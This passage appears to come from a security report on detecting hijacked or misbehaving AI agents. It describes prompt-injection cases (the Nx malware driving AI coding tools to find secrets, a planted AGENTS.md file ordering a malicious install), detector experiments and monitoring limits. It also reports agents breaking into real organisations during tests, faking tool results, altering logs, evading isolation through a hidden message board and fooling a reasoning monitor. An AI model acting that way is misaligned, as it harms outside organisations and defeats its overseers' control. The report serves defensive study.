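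The account that pays for the model can help with this. SesameOp used an account that OpenAI could link to the attackers and disable, and Neely points out that malware of this kind depends on providers that can refuse requests or suspend accounts. But Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that one malware framework can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys. The provider would then receive requests from a legitimate customer's account.

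A company can reduce the risk by requiring both the program and the service to be on its approved list. Agent Detector treats a finding as approved if either one is on the list. That is reasonable for finding employees' unapproved agents, but it would be a serious weakness in detecting malware. If a company approved OpenAI's service, any unknown program that contacted it would count as approved.

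The company also has to verify the program's identity, because malware can copy a name. An early version of Agent Detector read the signer's name from a program file without checking that the signature was valid, so anyone could have made a certificate in an AI company's name and signed a program with it. The version that Canale and Soulis tested checks the signature first.

These checks would stop an unknown program from passing as an approved agent just because it contacts the right service, but a hijacked agent would still pass them.

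## Does a hijacked agent leave different traces from a sound one?

Because a hijacked agent passes identity checks, a defender has to look for differences in what it does. Some are obvious, such as an agent collecting SSH keys while summarising a support ticket. But an attacker can also achieve a lot through actions that agents perform every day, such as installing a package or updating their own notes. In two documented hijackings, defenders found the attack mainly through evidence other than the agent's behaviour.

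### The Nx packages

Nx is a software build tool that developers download millions of times a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of Nx on npm. These versions stayed there for about four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account.

*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) describes an attack in which npm, after finishing an installation on the victim's computer, ran a script that collected login tokens for GitHub and npm, among other secrets. The script also looked for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository and uploaded the results there.

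The AI tools count as hijacked agents, but the attackers' malware was already running and could prompt them directly, so the attackers didn't need to hide a prompt in a web page or document.

Much of this activity was ordinary for a developer's computer. Many npm packages run a script after installation, coding agents search through folders, and developers' machines contact GitHub all day. Even the missing permission prompts would be weak evidence now, since Fishbein found that launches without them cause more false positives than anything else.

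The order of events was more revealing. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity sells monitoring software, ran one of the malicious versions under that software. The software flagged connections to GitHub's API during an npm install, because an installation doesn't normally need them. The process tree also showed the installation script starting a command that retrieves the user's GitHub token. But Kurmi ran this test after the attack was known, and on an automated build service, where installations vary much less than on a developer's laptop.

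The agent's parent process was another possible clue. People usually start a coding agent from a terminal or an editor, and few packages have a reason to start one during installation. A rule against packages doing this could have caught the hijacking before the agent read any files.

The Nx team recognised the malicious versions because they lacked the signed record that npm can attach to show where a package was built. The record was missing because the attackers had bypassed Nx's normal publishing process, but people could still install the versions from npm.

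The script also added a command to the victim's shell settings that tried to shut the computer down whenever a new terminal opened. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* notes that the script did nothing to hide its activity. A member of the Nx community reported suspicious behaviour about two hours after the first malicious release.

Many companies took longer to find out. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, most of which had not known the attack affected them. The script had often created the repositories under employees' own GitHub accounts, which the companies' logs didn't cover. Asking employees would not always have helped, because some had never chosen to install the malicious version. An Nx extension for VS Code had downloaded the latest release just to check its version number.

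The agents contributed less to the theft than the publicity suggested. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and Wiz analysed data from over a thousand of them. It concludes that the AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Only about half of the users had any of the three tools, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and in many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The script took the GitHub tokens itself, so a defender who watched only for hijacked agents would have missed the theft on the half or so of victims' machines that had no AI tool.

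### The planted AGENTS.md file

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a case from October 2026 in which the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following instructions in a text file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

Developers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how to work on a project. Codex reads the file when it starts in a folder that contains one. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that Claude Code has done the same since September if the folder has no CLAUDE.md file. An AGENTS.md file planted in a Downloads folder was 13 KB long and looked like normal engineering guidelines. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that, near the end,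 the file presented installing a malicious package as a step to complete before starting the user's task.

Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file in Downloads without a click. But David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company could not determine how this particular file got there.

Almost everything the agent did was routine. A user started it in a folder, it read the instruction file, and it tried to install a package. The installation stood out because the package's name was on a list of known malware. Forever Security says the campaign behind the package went unnoticed for about two years before researchers documented it. Checking the name against known malware would have missed the same installation at any point in those two years.

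The company's staff investigated where the instruction had come from only after the block. The Downloads folder is a strange place for project guidelines because it mostly holds files from the web, but coding agents run there too often for their presence alone to justify an alarm. About half of Forever Security's customers run coding agents in that folder, and VPNLab.io reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that started there. KIberblick notes that these figures come from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

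In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time. That is far more often than the AI tools produced anything useful in the Nx attack, perhaps because installing a package looks like normal preparation while searching a whole computer for secrets does not. If so, the requests that agents most often follow may also stand out least in endpoint records.

Scanning the file may not help much, since malicious instructions can be written in the same plain language as legitimate ones. Security products can also be slow to recognise malicious settings files. Google Cloud describes a malicious code editor settings file that the engines on VirusTotal missed for several days after it was submitted.

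Keeping agents out of Downloads would block only one way to hijack them. NVIDIA's red team found that a malicious software dependency could also plant instructions for Codex in an AGENTS.md file, although that attacker could already run code on the computer.

The file in Downloads also contained an instruction for the agent to rewrite its own configuration. Such a change could affect later sessions even after the user deletes the planted file. It is hard to recognise as an attack because agents have legitimate reasons to change their settings and notes.

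### When two writes look the same

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the operating system's records can reveal a self-state attack, in which an attacker gets an agent to corrupt its own memory, instruction and configuration files using permissions it already has. These files, the agent's "self-state", shape its later behaviour. The paper assumes that the attacker has already taken control of the agent's decisions, for example by prompt injection.

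Suppose an office agent keeps notes in a file called MEMORY.md. On Monday its user asks it to remember to send the weekly report to a colleague. On Tuesday a malicious web page gets it to add a similar note with an outsider's address. The operating system might record both changes like this:

| Recorded information | Monday's change | Tuesday's change |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (the account that acted) | The agent's account | The agent's account |
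| Object | MEMORY.md | MEMORY.md |
| Operation | Add text | Add text |
| Metadata | File grows by 60 bytes | File grows by 60 bytes |

Chen and colleagues write the overlap between such changes as an equation. Let a be the malicious operation, ℓ a legitimate operation on the same file, and π(x) the information about operation x that a detector receives. The two overlap if:

π(a) = π(ℓ)

A detector that uses only this information must then give both changes the same score, as with behavioural twins. Here the program's identity also matches, so adding the agent's name or signature to the evidence would not help the detector tell Monday's change from Tuesday's.

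The condition depends on what information the detector has. A detector with access to the note's text or the user's request has more information than the table contains and might tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues also don't claim that every self-state attack has a legitimate match. For example, deleting an agent's whole instruction file may look unlike anything the agent normally does. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often the overlap defeats a real detector.

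### What the detectors caught

Chen and colleagues ran a lightweight version of the OpenClaw agent on Linux and gave it four kinds of work: coding, research questions, computer operations and general office tasks. They recorded three sets of runs:

- 176 clean runs, for training the detectors that need a model of normal activity.
- 60 other clean runs, for counting false alarms. These came from 20 scenarios, each run three times. The agent changed its self-state in 32 runs and left it alone in 28.
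- 55 attack runs. In 35 of these, malicious text in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to make the change directly, for example by deleting a file or altering its permissions.

They compared four general detectors:

- AIDE compares files before and after a run and reports any that have changed.
- Falco applies fixed rules to system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. The rule here looked for changes to self-state files by the agent or its child processes.
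- STIDE learns which sequences of six system calls occur in clean runs and flags any sequence it hasn't seen.
- UNICORN builds a graph of the links between processes, files and connections, and flags graphs that differ too much from those of clean runs.

They also built two statistical baselines that use only the size and timing of writes to self-state files. They trained the pooled baseline on all the clean training runs together and the per-workload baseline on each kind of work separately.

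In the table, the last column covers only the clean runs in which the agent made a legitimate change to its self-state.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean runs flagged | Clean runs with a change flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Falco | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
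| UNICORN | 35 of 41 (85%) | 35 of 47 (74%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Pooled baseline | 19 of 23 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Per-workload baseline | 20 of 23 (87%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |

AIDE detected changes to the agent's self-state, whether or not they were malicious. As the last column shows, it flagged every clean run in which the agent changed its self-state and none of the clean runs in which it didn't. It therefore flagged legitimate changes slightly more often than malicious ones, which it flagged 95% of the time.

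Falco flagged 78% of attacks and 66% of clean runs in which the agent changed its self-state, but with so few runs this gap could easily be chance. STIDE flagged nearly everything, including 26 of the 28 clean runs in which the agent did not change its self-state. UNICORN failed to process some of the graphs, so its totals are smaller. Among the clean runs it could process, it flagged every one in which the self-state changed.

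Chen and colleagues collected data from five sources and checked that the sources recorded all 16 combinations of operation and file type tested. The detectors had accurate records of the changes but didn't distinguish the malicious ones from the rest, so missing telemetry doesn't explain these results.

AIDE's false-positive rate depends heavily on how often an agent changes its own files. Chen and colleagues counted these changes in all 236 clean runs. In the 60 coding runs, the agent changed one self-state item in nine runs and none in the rest, an average of 0.15 per run. In the operations runs, it changed about two per run on average. Alerting on every change might be tolerable for a coding agent that rarely updates its notes, but nearly useless for an agent that regularly adjusts its own settings.

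### Size and timing of writes

The two write baselines raised fewer false alarms because they ignore changes of a normal size at a normal time. They give each write a score:

score = max(|s − μₛ| / σₛ, |t − μₜ| / σₜ)

Here s is the change in the file's size, and t is the logarithm of the time since the previous write of the same kind. The means (μ) and standard deviations (σ) come from clean runs, and σₛ has a lower limit so that trivial differences in size don't produce high scores. A score of 2 or more raises an alarm.

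Suppose an agent's memory updates usually add 200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 50. At a normal time, an update of 320 bytes scores 2.4 and raises an alarm, while one of 250 bytes scores 1 and does not. Neither score depends on whether the text is malicious.

These baselines could assess only the 23 attacks with an identifiable write and usable data on its size. The other 32 included deletions and permission changes. Chen and colleagues classify those 32 as outside the method's coverage, not as misses, but a company that relied on the per-workload baseline alone would have received an alarm for only 20 of the 55 attacks, or 36%.

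In at least 12 of the uncovered attacks, the model itself made the change, so the gap isn't limited to the attacks that the researchers carried out by hand.

The per-workload baseline seems to have helped a little, flagging three fewer clean runs than the pooled baseline and catching one more attack. But the 95% confidence intervals for their false-positive rates overlap widely, at 5% to 32% for the pooled baseline and 0% to 27% for the per-workload one.

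Chen and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the same 23 attacks, using size, timing and related information. Two flagged only 3 of the 60 clean runs, but caught 15 and 13 of the attacks. The third caught 15 and flagged 7 clean runs. Every method that raised few false alarms either missed a large share of the attacks or could not assess them.

### Tracing a change to its source

Chen and colleagues tested whether provenance, the recorded chain of causes linking processes, files and connections, is a better way to tell these changes apart. They used 21 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, starting files, tools and model settings, but only one contained the malicious text.

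In all 42 runs, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. In 13 pairs of attack and clean runs, the researchers could also look for a link between the file the agent had read and the change it then made. They found one in 12 of the 13 attack runs and all 13 clean runs. In the other eight pairs, the text arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file for the operating system to record.

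A sound agent is expected to read a document and record something useful from it in a memory file. A hijacked agent follows the same steps but records something harmful.

Provenance can still help after something else has raised an alarm. Forever Security's staff began with a malicious package and worked back to the file that had told the agent to install it. An analyst who finds a suspicious note in an agent's memory can likewise trace it to its source document, then check whether other agents read that document. In the eight pairs without a recorded file, the analyst would need the agent's session record or network logs.

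Blocking changes has the same problem as detecting them. Chen and colleagues tried three Linux controls that stopped all six tested ways of altering the memory file, but also stopped an update the operator had approved. Backups stored where the agent's account couldn't reach them worked better, restoring the files after all eight attacks in a supplementary test. Someone still has to decide which backup predates the attack, and restoring it can discard legitimate changes made since.

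The experiment used only one lightweight agent on Linux, and its 60 clean test runs came from only 20 scenarios, which the researchers chose for variety rather than to represent typical use. They wrote the AIDE and Falco rules specifically for self-state files, so the results don't show how a commercial EDR product would perform. The overlap argument doesn't depend on Linux, but the percentages could be quite different on a company's Windows laptops.

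The experiment also leaves out many things an attacker might want from an agent. Chen and colleagues distinguish self-state attacks from attacks that cross a boundary, such as contacting a forbidden server. A company can often write a rule against boundary-crossing actions because the agent never needs to take them. A hijacked agent that uploads passwords to an unknown address may therefore be much easier to catch than one that changes a single line in its notes.

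### Detecting a hijacking by radio

All these detectors depend on the operating system to record events accurately. An attacker who uses a hijacked agent to gain full administrator rights could delete or forge the records. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by measuring the computer from outside.

Electronic circuits give off weak radio signals as the current in them changes, and different kinds of work produce different patterns. A database query, for example, uses the processor and memory differently from compressing log files. ClawGuard used two radio receivers about 2 cm from a laptop, one to follow the processor's activity and the other the memory's. It also recorded the temperature, because warming changes the signals.

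ClawGuard works on the agent's individual tool uses, which typically last several seconds. It divides each recording into overlapping half-second windows so that a short malicious step isn't averaged out over a long task. It calculates 320 features for each window, and a trained classifier labels the window as background, normal work or an attack. If the windows taken together look enough like an attack, ClawGuard flags the whole recording.

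The full collection contains 12,232 recordings of 16 harmless tasks and 22 attacks. In the main test, on 1,650 attack recordings and 10,150 normal ones, ClawGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118. It did much better than any detector in the self-state experiment, but the two tests aren't comparable. ClawGuard's attacks were separate activities with their own workloads, whereas those in the self-state experiment were small changes to a file that the agent often edits.

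Gan and colleagues also found that one of their two radio frequencies had partly picked up changes in the processor's clock speed rather than the work itself. They chose new frequencies by measurement and recorded again. ClawGuard then recognised 90.3% of the attacks but only 70% of the background recordings, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. The result covers only 14 of the 22 kinds of attack, because filtering the data removed the others.

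According to their description, the new recordings contained attacks and idle periods but none of the 16 harmless tasks, so the 70% doesn't show how often ClawGuard would mistake an agent's legitimate work for an attack at the new frequencies, which is what a defender most needs to know.

The way the researchers made the recordings may also partly explain the main result. In one analysis, the features contained about 18 times as much information about the recording cycle as about the task. Some of the harmless tasks and attacks also came from separate collections, with 8-second recordings for the tasks and 20-second recordings for the attacks. A classifier could then do well partly by recognising the collection. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on cycles that the classifier hadn't seen, but the risk remains if attacks and harmless tasks came from different sessions. In a smaller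 test that combined two such collections, ClawGuard caught 83% to 86% of attacks.

ClawGuard can't yet reconstruct what an agent did. Its F1 score averaged only 0.146 when identifying which of the 16 harmless tasks was running, although it could separate some pairs of tasks well. Gan and colleagues want to compare an agent's sequence of actions with a trusted copy of its intended plan, but they haven't tested this at scale.

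The equipment costs about $1,500, and the receivers have to stay very close to the computer. The main results come from one laptop, and Gan and colleagues report that moving to another device or a different day still requires recalibration. These limits might be acceptable for an important server in a rack, but they would be awkward for a laptop that its owner carries around.

Even with better receivers, ClawGuard would detect only attacks that measurably change the computer's physical activity. A hijacked agent emailing the wrong person uses the same tool in much the same way as a sound agent emailing the right person, so the radio signals may be almost identical.

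## How is an agent that misbehaves without an attacker noticed?

An approved agent can break into another company's computers or delete a project's files without any attacker telling it to. After a hijacking, investigators can trace the damage back to something hostile, such as a planted AGENTS.md file. Without an attacker, there is no planted text or hostile command channel to find. The agent's commands come from its usual model, and investigators who trace the damage back find the user's own request, which may have been reasonable.

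In most of the incidents that became public in 2026, AI companies were testing or using their own agents when the agents affected other organisations' computers. Those organisations could look for the agent as they would for any other outside intruder. The AI company had approved the program and assigned its task, but it had records that the victims lacked, covering the task, the agent's actions and often the model's written reasoning.

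### Six cases

The table below compares six cases. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Details of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests come from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment it published in September. The other three cases come from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

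| Case | Assigned task | What the agent did | Who noticed, and from what | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its security telemetry | About three to five days |
| Three Anthropic tests, the earliest in April | Break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Claude models broke into three real organisations' systems | Anthropic, from a review of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
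| A fourth Anthropic test, January | The same kind of exercise | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July | Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic, which told the police | 81 days until the police knew |
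| Medicare portal, 19 June | Research medical spending | An OpenAI agent broke in and retrieved non-public data | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | Up to 54 days, and 83 until OpenAI emailed the agency |
| File deletion, reported in September | Repair software for analysing stock-options data | A coding agent deleted about 48,000 live files | Not reported | Not reported |

The first three tasks called for hacking, though not of real companies. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case gives reason to doubt this, at least for other companies' models, because that agent's task was ordinary research. However, it was an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

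Several of the agents misbehaved after they couldn't do what they were asked. The Medicare agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that some ExploitGym tasks had no known solution and that agents looked for other ways to succeed. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of unintended action, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

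A defender might therefore watch for repeated failures, but well-behaved agents also fail and retry, as Codex did with the Python installer. The failures are more worrying if the agent then turns to a system unrelated to its task.

### What the affected organisations saw

Hugging Face was unusual among the organisations whose systems the agents broke into in that it caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week. eSecurity Planet reports that on 10 July an agent had found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, so detection came roughly three to five days later.

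According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used language models to separate significant events from routine ones in its security telemetry, and the significant events taken together revealed the compromise. The company then ran its own analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity.

The attack was also far noisier than anything Volt Typhoon does. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions in 4.5 days, or more than 160 an hour. Elastic argues in its analysis of the breach that its existing rules cover the main types of behaviour involved, such as collecting credentials and moving between groups of servers. Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, but the argument is plausible because human intruders do the same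 things. A company can therefore detect an intrusion without knowing that an agent is behind it.

Hugging Face could tell from its records that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but the records were much less likely to show why. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that an "AI agent framework" was responsible, and the next day OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack.

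By July, Anthropic had identified three organisations affected by its tests. It could at first contact only two, and neither had noticed anything, although the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

One automatic defence did work in these tests. PyPI's security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it there. By then, 15 systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI had dealt with the package, but whoever was running the test needed to know about it.

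The documented response by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, begins with OpenAI's email. The email arrived in an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff read it about 35 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI reported finding no evidence of access to patients' records.

The Philadelphia police had no intrusion to detect because Claude had only filled in a public form. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). After Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, the police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. Fortune does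 not report whether a person or a filter marked it. The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it gave nobody a reason to find out who had sent it, and a human prankster could have left the same record.

### What the developers' logs contained

The AI companies had much better evidence than the victims, but often nobody looked at it until months later. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found the first three incidents by the next day. It searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The oldest evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months.

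Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner.

The quick search also missed the fourth incident, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it depends on the first scan having selected the right transcripts and on Claude having judged other Claude models correctly.

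OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review, covering billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. At least 29 of the 83 days were therefore reporting delay, which better detection would not have shortened. The Philadelphia delay is harder to divide because Fortune gives the dates of the tip and Anthropic's call, but not when Anthropic discovered what Claude had done.

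Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier signs: unexpected communication between agents in May, and an outage in early July after agents had compromised an internal package server. Even an obvious outage can easily be mistaken for a technical fault. eSecurity Planet reports that agents found another way to exchange messages after the server was rebuilt.

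Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board. METR and Redwood Research did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their investigation can't explain why OpenAI didn't stop the agents sooner despite the earlier signs. The investigation also left out the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

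Even a developer's logs need some protection from the agents they cover. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The examples the investigators found were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some action logs they could reach, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. An agent might succeed in changing the original records if a company kept its only copy of the logs where the agent could write to them.

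### Mistake or recklessness?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't fit what people want from it. On this account, Claude had made an understandable mistake. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, and in its written reasoning Claude repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

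By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task, and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Researchers got many of the new findings by restarting a model from a point in the original transcript, editing the evidence it saw and observing whether its actions changed. When they gave Mythos 5 better evidence that its targets were real, it became more likely to mention possible real-world harm but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that believing the targets were fake wasn't its only reason for attacking.

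Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake about permission therefore seems to have influenced its behaviour, though Anthropic still considers that behaviour reckless because the model almost never checked.

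An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns. The harmless ending may therefore have been luck, although it looks like good judgement in the original transcript. Nobody could have learned this from the logs of one run, even if they were complete.

Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning once a run has ended, and found that it would have missed the PyPI case because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic already knew what those monitors had to catch, so they may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

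The evidence for the OpenAI agents' motives is weaker. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. They rarely saw agents trying to deceive people. But the investigators could not run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away, as a commenter notes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. So they couldn't test the stated motives by changing the evidence, which Anthropic was able to do.

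The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. In their account, quoted in another comment in the same discussion, one AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators found no evidence that either had deliberately understated the problem.

Some defenders think motive is secondary. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its four incidents. For a company that wants to prevent the next break-in, isolation is probably the first thing to fix.

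Isolation isn't always possible, though, because many useful agents need access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

A developer who fixes only the network settings also leaves the model unchanged. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well those rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

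### What endpoint records could have shown

The coding agent that deleted the 48,000 files seems to have made a mistake. It was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. According to SC Media UK, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those as well. The deletion took less than two minutes and damaged the project's Git repository so badly that nobody could recover the file history.

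Endpoint software could have recorded a coding agent, or a shell it had started, deleting at least 400 files a second. A rule against mass deletion might have stopped this partway through, whatever the cause. But an analyst reading the alert afterwards would have had trouble telling why the files were deleted. The agent might have misunderstood the junctions, or it might have known that they led to live files and deleted them anyway to finish the job. A hijacked agent told to destroy the project could have left the same process tree and list of deleted files.

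The order of deletions might help a little, because a mistake is more likely if they began in the test folder and spread through a junction than if the agent went straight to the live files. To tell a mistake from recklessness, the analyst would want to know whether the agent had been warned about the junctions or had noticed them itself. That information would be in its session record, if anywhere. SC Media UK does not report the agent's reasoning, so its description of the case as a misunderstanding is difficult to check.

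Endpoint and network records would have been more useful in Anthropic's tests, at least for detecting that something was wrong. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, so any connection to an outside address meant that the isolation had failed, regardless of what Claude believed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That should make the same check possible there.

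On an ordinary laptop, an agent has good reasons to contact outside addresses, so the check would be much less informative. The Medicare agent could have visited the statistics portal for a legitimate purpose. Commands running on the portal's server suggested an intrusion, but a sensor there could not have shown that the agent's task was to research medical spending, or whether someone had planted instructions in a page it had read earlier.

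Tracing an action to its source doesn't necessarily rule out a hijacking either. Mythos 5 read setup instructions inside its exercise and then published a malicious package. Similarly, the agent in the AGENTS.md case read a file and then tried to install a malicious package. An analyst would have to read both documents to learn that the AGENTS.md file had ordered the installation, while the setup instructions had asked for nothing malicious and Mythos 5 had thought of the attack on its own.

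## Where do behavioural baselines break down?

A behavioural baseline estimates what is normal on a machine from past activity and uses that estimate to detect unusual behaviour. Defenders need such an estimate on an ordinary laptop, unlike in a sealed test environment, where the normal number of outside connections is zero. However, computer-use agents violate several of the assumptions behind behavioural baselines.

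### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, an analyst chooses an entity, such as an account or a program, and a feature to measure. They record the feature during a period that seems free of attacks, then calculate its mean and standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. Chen and colleagues did this with the size and timing of an agent's writes to its own files. A simpler baseline could use the number of files an agent writes in each session.

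Suppose a coding agent wrote 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 files in five clean sessions. The mean (μ) is 10 and the standard deviation (σ) is about 3.2. A new session with x files gets this score:

z = |x − μ| / σ

A detector that raises an alarm at a score of 2 or more would flag a session with 18 files, which scores 2.5, but not one with 11 files, which scores 0.3. Yet the agent in the 18-file session may have been renaming a function throughout a project at the user's request, while one of the files in the 11-file session could contain a backdoor.

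Other baselines use a list of what happened in the clean period, rather than a mean or standard deviation, and flag anything new. The list might include which programs ran and which addresses the computer contacted.

A threshold of 2 can flag many harmless sessions. If the values follow a bell curve, about 5% of harmless ones score 2 or more. A detector that scores each write separately can raise a false alarm on any of them, so about 37% of harmless sessions with ten independent writes would trigger at least one.

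### Rare attacks and many false alarms

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is, to intrusion detection.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is a hijacking. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 20/23 (87%) and a false-positive rate of 7/60 (12%). These rates come from Chen and colleagues' per-workload baseline and only illustrate the arithmetic, since the 20/23 excludes attacks that the baseline could not assess.

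- False alarms per day: 9,999 × 7/60 ≈ 1,167
- Real alarms per day: 1 × 20/23 ≈ 0.87
- Precision: 0.87 / (0.87 + 1,167) ≈ 0.07%

At five minutes per alarm, the company's analysts would need about 97 hours a day to check them all. Even if the system caught every hijacking, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,500.

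Showing that a detector was that good would also take a very large test. A detector that raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs could still have an actual false-positive rate of almost 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 11,500, a tester would need about 34,500 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested behavioural baselines in a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. Baselines for the company's people, devices, services and jobs found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found only 7%.

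Canale got much better results by combining weak signals about the same person or machine. Each signal has a weight, w, which is lower if the rule behind it fires often. A new signal raises the entity's risk, r, as follows:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

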